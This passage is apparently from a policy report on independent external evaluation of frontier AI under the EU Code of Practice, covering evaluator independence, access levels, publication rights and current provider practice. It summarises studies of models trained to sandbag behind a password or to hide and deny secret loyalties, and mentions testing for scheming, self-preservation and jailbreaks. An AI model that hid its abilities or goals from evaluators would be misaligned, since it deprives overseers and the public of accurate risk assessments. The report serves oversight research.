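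Of the published proposals, this is the closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It would remove the incentive in the €200,000 example because the provider would no longer decide who gets the next contract. Its main weakness is that the fee structure is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless the law or their customers gave them a reason to join.

An EU version would require a change to the Code, because under Appendix 3.5 the signatory appoints the evaluator. The AI Office might only need to list three qualified evaluators for each risk and let the provider reject one. The provider could still object to a team that works for a rival, but could not seek out a lenient one.

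Funding is easier to reform without new legislation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. A common fund would stop a single company from punishing its evaluator, but the companies would still share an interest in cheap and lenient tests. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves companies considerable room to decide against it. A fixed levy that the companies could not reduce would be safer than contributions they could withdraw.

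Accreditation works best as a supplement to other safeguards. The AI Office's planned scores could keep out evaluators that fail a basic test of independence, but they may not stop payment from influencing the evaluators that pass. Credit rating agencies were well-established firms, and their ratings still rose when issuers started paying them.

Under rotation, an evaluator that knows it cannot test the same provider again for three years has little to gain from pleasing it. EU law already limits how long one firm may audit a listed company, normally to ten years, and bars the lead auditor from taking a senior job at that company for two years afterwards. If two teams are qualified to evaluate a risk, two providers could swap evaluators. If only one is, rotation would leave both providers without an evaluator, and they could then rely on the Code's exemption for failed searches. A cooling-off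 period for job moves is less disruptive, although it might discourage some people from becoming evaluators.

Government institutes avoid commercial pressure, but those that depend on companies to grant access voluntarily have the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them. Publicly funding private evaluators, as the AI Office does through its contract with METR, has similar advantages and may be easier to expand.

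Making evaluators more independent would not be enough if their tests were too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The warning carries extra weight because the Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and so is unlikely to oppose outside evaluation itself.

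The same could happen under the Code. A provider could commission a small test from an evaluator with no conflicts of interest, publish the good result and let customers think an outsider had found the whole model safe. The AI Office can make this harder without waiting for a new funding system. It could ask each signatory for the evaluator's contract, the fee, details of any other business between the two, and a list of tests the evaluator proposed but the provider declined. That list would be the most revealing, because a narrow scope is hard to notice from the finished report.

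## What access, information and time must evaluators get before release?

Before release, a signatory must give its external evaluators adequate access to the model, along with the information, time and other resources they need for their tests. Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter sets the same terms for external evaluators as for the provider's own testers. Many of these terms apply only "as appropriate" for the risk and the test, so an evaluator cannot always demand all of them.

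### Access to the model

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its answers, but sees nothing of how it produced them. Samwald and colleagues name several deeper kinds of access, each of which can reveal something that the answers hide:

- Chains of thought, the model's written reasoning, can show whether a wrong answer came from ignorance or from a decision to hold back.
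- Logits are the scores a model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and they convert directly into probabilities. They show how close the model came to giving a different answer.
- Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from prompt to answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them that tend to accompany a lie.
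- Gradients show how a small change to the prompt or the parameters would change the output. Testers can use them to search systematically for prompts that defeat the safeguards.
- The version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version (one without the training to refuse harmful requests), shows what the model knows. The public version may simply refuse a question about nerve agents, which leaves its knowledge untested.

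Token probabilities are most useful for rare answers. Suppose a model correctly names a critical step in making a nerve agent only once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the right answer, but if a million people each asked once, about 1,000 would get it. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for answers short enough to specify in advance, so evaluators still need to read a good sample of full responses.

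The list in Appendix 3.4 omits fine-tuning. However, Appendix 3.2 names it among the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and signatories must give evaluators enough access for the tests in Appendix 3. A signatory could therefore hardly refuse fine-tuning access when a test depends on it. Evaluators have a weaker claim to the model's parameters, which the list also omits, because the provider can let outsiders fine-tune the model and study its activations while keeping the parameters on its own computers.

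### Information, time and resources

Evaluators should also get information, as appropriate, including the model's specifications, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The system prompt may explain why a model avoids a subject it can handle well. Training data can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. Past results help evaluators check their own work. If the provider's staff got the model to complete 30% of a set of tasks and the evaluators get it to complete only 15%, the evaluators have probably missed something.

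More information does not always improve a test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated auditor had access to a codebase and transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. The transcripts did not convincingly help, and the codebase sometimes led the auditor to elicit less of the behaviour it was looking for. Human experts may use such material better, but the result is a reason to ask for information that is useful for a particular test.

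Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, so it is not a fixed minimum. Because the appendix ties the time to the method's novelty, a provider could justify 10 days for tests the same team ran on the previous version, while a new method might need 40.

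Appendix 3.4 does not specify when the 20-day period starts. If evaluators get ordinary access on day 1 but the helpful-only version on day 13, they have only eight days for the tests that need that version. It would be fairer to start counting when the evaluators have everything a test requires.

Signatories must also provide enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks, lets the model try each one ten times, and allows four hours per attempt. The attempts would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months, if run one after another. With 50 running at once, they would take a little over three days, which would leave time to repeat them if the software turned out to be faulty.

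Engineering support serves a similar purpose. A test program may crash halfway through a task, or the model may refuse a harmless step, and a careless analysis would count either as a failure. Samwald and colleagues therefore require budgets and support for inspecting the results, so testers can fix bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

### Security limits and the ban on monitoring tests

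Signatories must consider the security risks of deeper access and protect the model during the evaluation. If evaluators need background checks under Appendix 4.4, the provider should start them early, since days spent waiting for clearance could not fairly count as testing time.

Appendix 4.3 adds rules for any interface through which people or software reach unreleased parameters. The provider must authorise each person, use multi-factor authentication, review permissions at least every six months, and give less protected access to only a few people. It must also make theft through the interface harder, for example by limiting how much output the model can produce in a given time. A strict limit would prevent the 50 parallel runs in the hacking example, so the provider would have to raise it for the evaluator or choose another protection.

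Signatories may store or analyse test runs only with the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a company could keep the questions and train its next model on them, or fix only the weaknesses it knew the evaluators were looking for.

An evaluator may have to keep its tasks and detailed results confidential. SecureBio, for example, has a private set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much worse on the private tasks may have seen the others before. SecureBio also reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot improve their scores by working on particular tasks. The private set would lose its value if a provider copied the questions when SecureBio submitted them to the model.

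The ban can be hard to follow because providers may have good reasons to look at test records. A provider may want to scan for misuse while outsiders use a version of its model that does not refuse requests. Its engineers may need to see failed test runs to repair them, and the Model Report must include random samples of inputs and outputs. All of this requires the evaluator's permission, so the contract should state who may see which records, and for how long. The Code does not expressly stop a provider from making broad permission a condition of hiring an evaluator. Doing so would comply with the ban's wording but defeat its purpose of protecting the integrity of the tests.

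### Does deeper access change the results?

Recent experiments have measured what evaluators gain from deeper access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

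The second team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, which improved its result to two out of five. More usefully, training on a single example of a correct answer to the test made both sandbaggers perform at their full ability.

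The same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores, so it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. This matters less for a risk assessment, because an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs its full score, whether the model was hiding its ability or merely needed an example. The finding supports giving evaluators the ability to fine-tune, though a model that conceals its abilities for its own reasons may be harder to unlock than one that responds to a password. The time limit may also have affected the result. The experiment allowed 240 person-hours, while four people working eight-hour days would have 640 in 20 business days.

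In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of access depends heavily on the task. They trained probes for three kinds of audit and varied the access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe. When the auditor only had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and larger probes helped, but deeper access made little difference because the outputs already contained most of the necessary information.

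Access mattered more for detecting lies in four open language models. Goyal and colleagues scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no activations scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts plus activations from the layer closest to the output scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer, the score was 0.98, and adding more layers made almost no difference on average. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. Even those with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on these, so a good result on one kind of deception is poor evidence that a probe would detect another.

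Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can tell that a developer has returned the model's answer to a different question, a problem that affects anyone who works through a provider's interface. Probes given only the final answers of small models built for the experiment did no better than guessing. On average, their scores rose by 0.08 with the logits, a further 0.06 with the layers closest to the output, and a further 0.05 with the layers closest to the input.

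*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general need for access to internals. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

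Tools that used activations did less well. They helped with some of the easier models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one method of steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%. The agent often used tools badly, so human experts might have got more out of the activations. The best tool works only if the provider lets the evaluator send text without the chat format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. The experiment therefore supports flexible black-box access more strongly than it supports the access that the public gets.

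Access to a model's internals can also reveal problems that black-box tests miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed a model's activations directly and often found substantial bias where tests of its answers showed little.

These experiments suggest that good tools and a helpful-only version may be enough to measure many abilities. The case for access to fine-tuning and activations is strongest when evaluators must check whether the model is hiding something, so this access is especially relevant to loss of control. All the evidence comes from open models or small models built for research, mostly with faults that researchers had planted. Faults that arise by accident in a leading commercial model could be easier or harder to find.

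### Three levels of access

Providers and evaluators can disagree about what "adequate" and "as appropriate" require. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes a common vocabulary. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines them into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. It matches each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

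| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: answers, chains of thought, helpful-only and partly trained versions, and the option to switch off safety filters | Grey-box: also fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | White-box: also full activations, gradients and logits, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Also detailed test methods and non-public tool settings | Also full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds |
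| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Proposed match in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The researchers proposed the match with the Code themselves, and parts of it are open to challenge. They treat 20 business days as a requirement, although the Code gives the figure only as an example. They also class full access to activations and gradients as beyond the state of the art, partly because no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. But Appendix 3.4 names both, so a signatory cannot dismiss a request for them as going beyond the Code. Since the Code often expects at least the state of the art, AL1 is a doubtful default for a company's most capable models.

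AL1 fits a minor update, such as the earlier example of a flagship model whose hacking score rose from 40% to 43%. An external evaluator for cyber offence can repeat its earlier tests on the helpful-only version, switch the filters on and off, and read the model's reasoning where the results changed. This requires little access beyond AL1 and perhaps less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates in general, but many of those will need no external evaluator because they qualify as similarly safe.

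Now suppose the next model solves 75% of the hacking tasks and can work unaided for a week. The provider concedes that the model could help attackers and relies on filters to stop them. The cyber evaluators therefore need to see how the filters respond and test whether fine-tuning removes the model's refusals. Both belong to AL2. For loss of control, the provider argues that the model does not try to evade oversight. An evaluator would want activations to check for deception, and perhaps the full transcripts of internal tests, which belong to AL3.

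The proposed criteria do not make clear which of these levels applies. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for "significant capability jumps" and AL3 for "step-changes", and a provider could describe the new model as either. They also suggest AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation results, but under the Code those results must always inform that decision. The levels are most useful as a list of options when negotiating a contract, and the researchers say companies can use them this way. When choosing a level, it helps to start with the provider's reason for thinking the model is safe, and then ask what access an outsider would need to prove it wrong.

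### What deeper access costs, and how to reduce the risks

Deeper access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and that those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Leaks could also help criminals, because evaluators collect methods for defeating safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to prepare a cyberattack.

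These are good reasons for precautions, but they do not apply equally to every item. Anyone who stole the parameters would have the whole model, whereas activations for a few thousand prompts reveal far less. Most of the tests in Appendix 3 do not create a risk of parameter theft, so the value of the parameters is not a good reason for a provider to refuse all deeper access.

Evaluations also take up the time of the provider's staff, who must set up accounts, answer questions and supervise sensitive work. AI Office officials and independent experts have written that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article*. A standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the work, especially if the same evaluation team returns for each new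 model.

Delay is a more difficult problem because providers often change a model until shortly before release. Waiting for the final version delays the launch by about four weeks, but evaluators who start earlier may test a model that differs from the one customers get. A sensible compromise is to develop and run the tests on a nearly finished version, then repeat the most important ones on the final version. Deeper access can also save time. For example, evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer samples for a precise estimate.

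Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risks of wider access, and that the benefits might outweigh those risks, since companies already accept outside assessments voluntarily. Their argument from available safeguards is stronger than their argument from voluntary assessments. Most of those assessments involved only limited access, often for about a week, so they show little about how companies would weigh the drawbacks of AL2 or AL3.

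One such safeguard is a structured interface. The evaluator might send a prompt and request the activations from one layer, and the provider's computers would return those activations but never the parameters. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a single layer could provide most of the benefit for detecting lies. However, detection in one of their four models, Mistral, kept improving with deeper layers, so a provider should check whether one layer is enough.

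Accounts that expire automatically and records of who connected can add protection. These records must not be used to evade the ban on storing test runs. A provider can record who logged in, when, and how much computing power they used without keeping the prompts or answers.

Secure enclaves protect both sides' secrets. An enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read, and it can prove cryptographically which software it is running. The provider puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, found that existing methods for outside testing rarely considered the evaluator's privacy. An enclave can protect that privacy by making the monitoring that the Code forbids technically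 impossible.

On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which evaluators could not see the weights (the parameters) of a Gemini model and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation organisation AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and UK AISI had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

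The pilot is progress, since both sides had something to protect. But Flash-Lite is a small, older model, and the pilot involved running confidential prompts, which is simpler than fine-tuning a model or studying its activations. It also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that the enclave's technical guarantees would hold against Google, which supplied it. Enclaves are already a reasonable way to address fears about leaked test questions, but they are not yet a proven way to give full white-box access to a flagship model.

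### The Commission's own access

The European Commission gets broader terms when it evaluates a model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out these terms. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| | External evaluators under the Code | The Commission under the regulation |
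|---|---|---|
| Depth | Adequate for the tests, including activations and gradients as appropriate | Can include source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can access |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Named, as appropriate | Not named |
| Time | 20 business days or more as an example | No set duration; each decision sets a deadline for granting access |
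| Technical capacity | Adequate computing budget and engineering support | The decision can set minimum speed and capacity |
| Monitoring | No storage or analysis of test runs without permission | The Commission can have logging turned off as far as necessary |

The access must still be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission cannot demand a model's weights merely because the regulation mentions them. The rules on monitoring also differ, as the Code requires a provider to get permission to keep records of test runs, while the regulation apparently lets it keep its usual logs until the Commission tells it to stop.

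Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, and for an explicit right to test versions both with and without safeguards. The final text, like the March 2026 draft, includes neither. The lack of a set duration may matter little, because the Commission decides when its own evaluation is finished. The Commission can probably also get a helpful-only version, since its access can extend to everything employees have and must cover every element necessary for the evaluation. An explicit rule would still have prevented arguments about whether an unreleased version counts as part of "the model concerned", especially if the provider's staff rarely use it or the provider would have to create one.

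An external evaluator cannot invoke any of these powers. If a provider offers too little access, the evaluator can decline the work or describe the missing access in its report, but Appendix 3.5 gives it no way to enforce the terms.

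## What may evaluators publish, and what can they test after release?

Evaluators who test a model before release may publish only what their contract with the provider allows. After release, Measure 3.5 of the safety chapter requires the signatory to give selected evaluators free access to the model. The signatory may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they meet five conditions. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

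### Reports on tests before release

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory must include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, but only so far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". Giving a report to the Office therefore does not make it public. Including a report also does not imply that the signatory endorses it, so the signatory's disagreement with a report is no reason to leave it out.

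The word "maintain" limits what evaluators gain from this rule, because they can only maintain control they already have. If an evaluator has signed a contract that lets the provider approve every publication, Measure 7.4 does not override it, because the contract is one of the existing confidentiality obligations that the measure preserves.

The definition of independence does not clearly fill this gap, because an evaluator can reach its conclusions freely even if the public never sees them. The AI Office could still count a publication veto against an evaluator under the scoring system the European Commission has described.

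Evaluators also have no duty to publish anything or even write a report. The Office would still receive the relevant results in the Model Report, but the public might not learn that the test took place.

A provider might also cite confidentiality to justify keeping a report from the Office. This argument is convincing if the secrets belong to somebody else, such as an evaluator with a private set of tasks, but much weaker if they are the provider's own, because the provider can agree to share them. Samwald and colleagues also require signatories to submit the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, and Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of what the Office receives.

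In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the terms that leading developers offered to outside testers:

- **Anthropic and xAI** let evaluators publish after a company review, with possible redactions.
- **OpenAI** required its approval before evaluators could publish results from before release, because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. They needed no approval to publish tests they had run independently on the released model.
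- **Google DeepMind** let outside testers choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. It did not name the testers.

Some of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, and the terms may have changed since. These terms show that evaluators can control their methods without controlling what is published. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes some outside testing as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods to reach a claim or assessment. But OpenAI had the final say on which of their findings went into its system card, the document it publishes with a new model. METR published its full report on GPT-5, so an approval requirement does not always keep findings from the public.

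### Direct reporting to the AI Office

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that external evaluators received. Alternatively, the signatory can arrange for the evaluators to give this information directly to the AI Office when it submits the report.

This is useful if the two sides disagree about the access, for example because the helpful-only version arrived late. But the signatory chooses between the two routes, and if it writes the description itself, the evaluator may never see it. An evaluator could protect itself by asking for the direct route in its contract.

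The direct route covers access and resources, not findings. An evaluator that wants to send the Office its conclusions separately must check whether its contract allows this. Measure 8.3 offers some support. One of its indicators of a healthy risk culture is that a signatory does not retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, obtained through their work for the company. This wording is broad enough to include an outside evaluator's staff, but the indicators are only examples, so the measure is not a firm guarantee.

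The EU's whistleblower directive gives individuals stronger protection when they report breaches of the Act, and it can cover contractors as well as employees. It is less useful to an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability but has no reason to think the provider has broken the law. In their statement on the European Commission's text, the chairs recommended a dedicated AI Office channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets. The Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025.

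### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe the safeguards and the risk assessment results at a high level. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective if published.

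The measure does not require the summary to name the external evaluators, describe their access or include their reports. A signatory could write that "internal and external testing" supported its decision, even if the external part was a small test with an alarming result. The AI Office could notice this by comparing the summary with the full report, but customers and other researchers could not.

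Some proposals for evaluators placed inside companies would go further. The AI Evaluator Forum wants these evaluators to have full editorial control, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 is about monitoring models on the market. It requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

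- the most capable released version of the model for the systemic risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and its chains of thought, if available.

Access to the last two can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. Many companies hide a model's full chain of thought from users, and few customers can use a version that does not refuse harmful requests.

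Free access also matters for ordinary versions. Suppose a university group runs a model ten times on each of 200 tasks, using two million tokens per run. At €5 per million tokens, the experiment costs €20,000, which could be more than a small group can spend on one paper. The measure removes this cost but does not require the signatory to pay the researchers for their time.

The signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the parameters. Unlike the rules for testing before release, Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients, fine-tuning or engineering support. Researchers could argue that access without them is not "adequate" for a particular risk, but they have a weaker case than evaluators testing before release.

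Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", which suggests that researchers can apply to be evaluators, whereas before release the provider looks for them. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for each kind of access. A company could therefore let 50 groups test the public version and only five test the helpful-only version, which would be reasonable because the helpful-only version carries a greater risk of misuse.

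The provider still writes and applies the criteria, and it does not have to publish how many people applied or why it rejected any of them. A public rule requiring applicants to have "a constructive relationship with the company" would be easy to criticise, but a provider could use a neutral rule about experience to reject its critics without outsiders noticing.

As with testing before release, the duty does not apply to a risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. However, Measure 3.5 does not repeat the exemption for failed searches. A signatory that found no qualified evaluator for harmful manipulation before release must still offer access for that risk afterwards. It has to publish its criteria and consider whoever applies. This partly makes up for the missing test, although by then the public is already using the model.

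More people may also be able to evaluate a model after its release. The expertise requirements in Appendix 3.5 apply to evaluations before release, while Measure 3.5 requires only independence and suitable selection criteria for those afterwards. A doctoral student with a promising new method could be a sensible choice after release, even if nobody would appoint her as the only evaluator beforehand.

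### Protection from retaliation

A signatory may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Legal retaliation would include suing a researcher for breaking terms of service that forbid jailbreaks. Technical retaliation would include closing her account or slowing it down. The protection applies as long as the evaluator meets five conditions:

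1. She does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it.
2. She does not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If she does access such data, she collects only what is necessary, does not spread it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows.
3. She does not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
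4. She does not use her findings to threaten the signatory, users or others. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
5. She follows the signatory's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

The procedure in the fifth condition must limit how long the signatory can delay or block publication to at most 30 business days (about six weeks) from the date the signatory is made aware of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary.

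The protection also does not expressly cover commercial retaliation, such as ending a research grant or never hiring the evaluator again. It appears to protect only evaluators who receive access under Measure 3.5, so someone who finds the same flaw with an ordinary paid account has to rely on the company's own policies. Researchers are not parties to the Code, so they may find it difficult to enforce in court. The safest course is to have the five conditions written into the access agreement.

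Companies need to copy the conditions in METR's example framework carefully. The list follows the words "as long as evaluators do not", but the fifth item begins with "Adhere". Read literally, the framework protects only researchers who ignore the disclosure procedure. This is plainly a drafting slip, but a company that copied it into a real policy would confuse the researchers it meant to reassure.

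The rules on test records are looser after release than before. Signatories can store and analyse evaluation results without the evaluators' permission, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They still need permission to train their models on the inputs or outputs. Evaluators with secret test questions might therefore prefer to run the model on their own computers if its parameters are available.

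| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The provider supplies computing power and other resources, and normally pays a fee | Access is free, but evaluators fund their own work |
| Who is chosen | Qualified evaluators whom the provider finds and appoints | Independent evaluators selected under criteria the provider publishes |
| What is accessible | The model before release, including its internals as appropriate | The most capable released version, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
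| What evaluators may publish | Whatever their contract allows | Their findings, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days |
| What is protected | Test runs, which the provider may not store or analyse without permission | Evaluators, against legal and technical retaliation, and test runs, against use in training without permission |

### When a provider wants silence

Suppose a university researcher has access to a released model under Measure 3.5. She finds a series of prompts that reliably gets the public version to write working code for attacking power stations. On Monday 6 September 2027 she sends the provider a full report. The provider asks her not to publish anything and reminds her that its terms of service prohibit jailbreaks.

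The provider cannot use those terms against her if she has met the five conditions. Leaving public holidays aside, it can delay her paper until Monday 18 October. The period starts when the provider is made aware of the findings, even if it has not yet confirmed them, so she should keep proof of that date.

In early October the provider says it needs three more months to fix the flaw. It has a good case for keeping the prompts secret, since anyone could use them against the live model, but a much weaker case for suppressing the whole paper. A version that describes the type of flaw, how often the attack succeeded and which safeguards failed would help customers protect themselves without telling attackers how to exploit it. It would be sensible to publish that version on 18 October and the prompts after the fix.

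If the provider refuses even this, the researcher has to decide whether to publish while unsure that the protection applies. If a court or the AI Office later accepts that a longer delay was exceptionally necessary, she will have broken the fifth condition. She could reduce the risk by sending her findings to the Office first. The Office has no formal role in settling such disputes under Measure 3.5, but it can ask the provider why its safeguards failed and why the fix is taking so long.

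If a researcher finds a reliable way around the safeguards, the provider may also have to update its Model Report and restrict the model or improve the safeguards, whether or not the researcher publishes the finding.

If the researcher had instead found the flaw before release, under a contract that required the provider's approval to publish, the provider would have to report the result to the AI Office but could keep her paper from the public. After release, she could apply for access under Measure 3.5 to repeat the test on the released model, though the provider might reject her application. She would also have to keep anything she had learned in confidence out of the new paper.

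### Have signatories opened this access?

As of early December 2026, it is unclear which signatories have published selection criteria under Measure 3.5 or opened the access it describes. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison does not answer this because it covers testing before release. OpenAI permits publication of independent tests of its released models, which is helpful but is not evidence that researchers get free access or a version with fewer safeguards.

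More recent evidence is also indirect. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Companies do not have to include their selection criteria in their frameworks, so their absence would prove little. GovAI wrote in September that outside evaluations had mostly tested models before deployment. This suggests that testing after release was less common, though researchers may have tested released models through ordinary accounts.

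Some outside evaluators, such as METR, get free access. But an arrangement with one well-known organisation does not let less familiar groups apply, as a programme with public criteria would.

Researchers had complained about this before the Code existed. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) drew on interviews with researchers and examined voluntary access programmes at OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. It found that the programmes varied and were often insufficient for public-interest research. Because developers decided who got access, they could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

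The first four of those companies have since signed the Code. Published criteria and protection from retaliation address part of Mozilla's criticism, but the companies still choose who gets access. The AI Office could find out whether they choose fairly by asking each signatory for its criteria, how many applications it has received for each kind of access, and why it rejected applicants. It could also ask how often the signatory has delayed publication beyond 30 business days.

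## What external evaluation have providers arranged so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI now regularly have outside organisations test their flagship models before release, mostly for biological risk, cyber offence and loss of control. Most tests whose length is public took fewer than 20 business days. The published accounts describe access to the models' answers and written reasoning, but not to their internals.

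The table combines the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of company practice with later reports by Anthropic and SecureBio. Companies often disclose only the longest time any evaluator had, so others testing the same model may have had less. The two rows for 2026 each cover one evaluator's work, although other outsiders also tested those models.

| Provider and model | Evaluators named | Risks covered | Time | Deepest access described | Evaluator's own report |
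|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Loss of control | Less than a week | Early version through an API | Allowed after company review; Anthropic published a summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | AI research ability | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning | Findings printed in Anthropic's system card |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and UK AISI | Biological, chemical, cyber, loss of control | Longest: over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only version without filters | METR published a full report |
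| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Biological | 15 business days | Version without biological safeguards | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Undisclosed | Chemical to nuclear, cyber, autonomy, societal | Longest: over 3 weeks, at most 5 | API with safety filters off | No; Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Not stated | Longest: over 5 weeks | Helpful-only version without filters | Allowed after company review |
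| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | No external testing mentioned | – | – | – | – |

### Practice in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than two months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test it. Apollo looked for strategic deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. UK AISI looked for self-preservation and for signs that the model recognised tests, and checked its results by changing key features of the test environment. A team can run its existing tests in four or five days but has little time to follow up a surprising result.

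OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5, by far the longest list in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. They included specialists in each field, two government institutes and Microsoft's red team. Microsoft was an odd choice for independent testing because it held a large stake in OpenAI and stood to gain from a successful release. It might still have met the part of the Code's definition that concerns dependence, since it did not depend on OpenAI.

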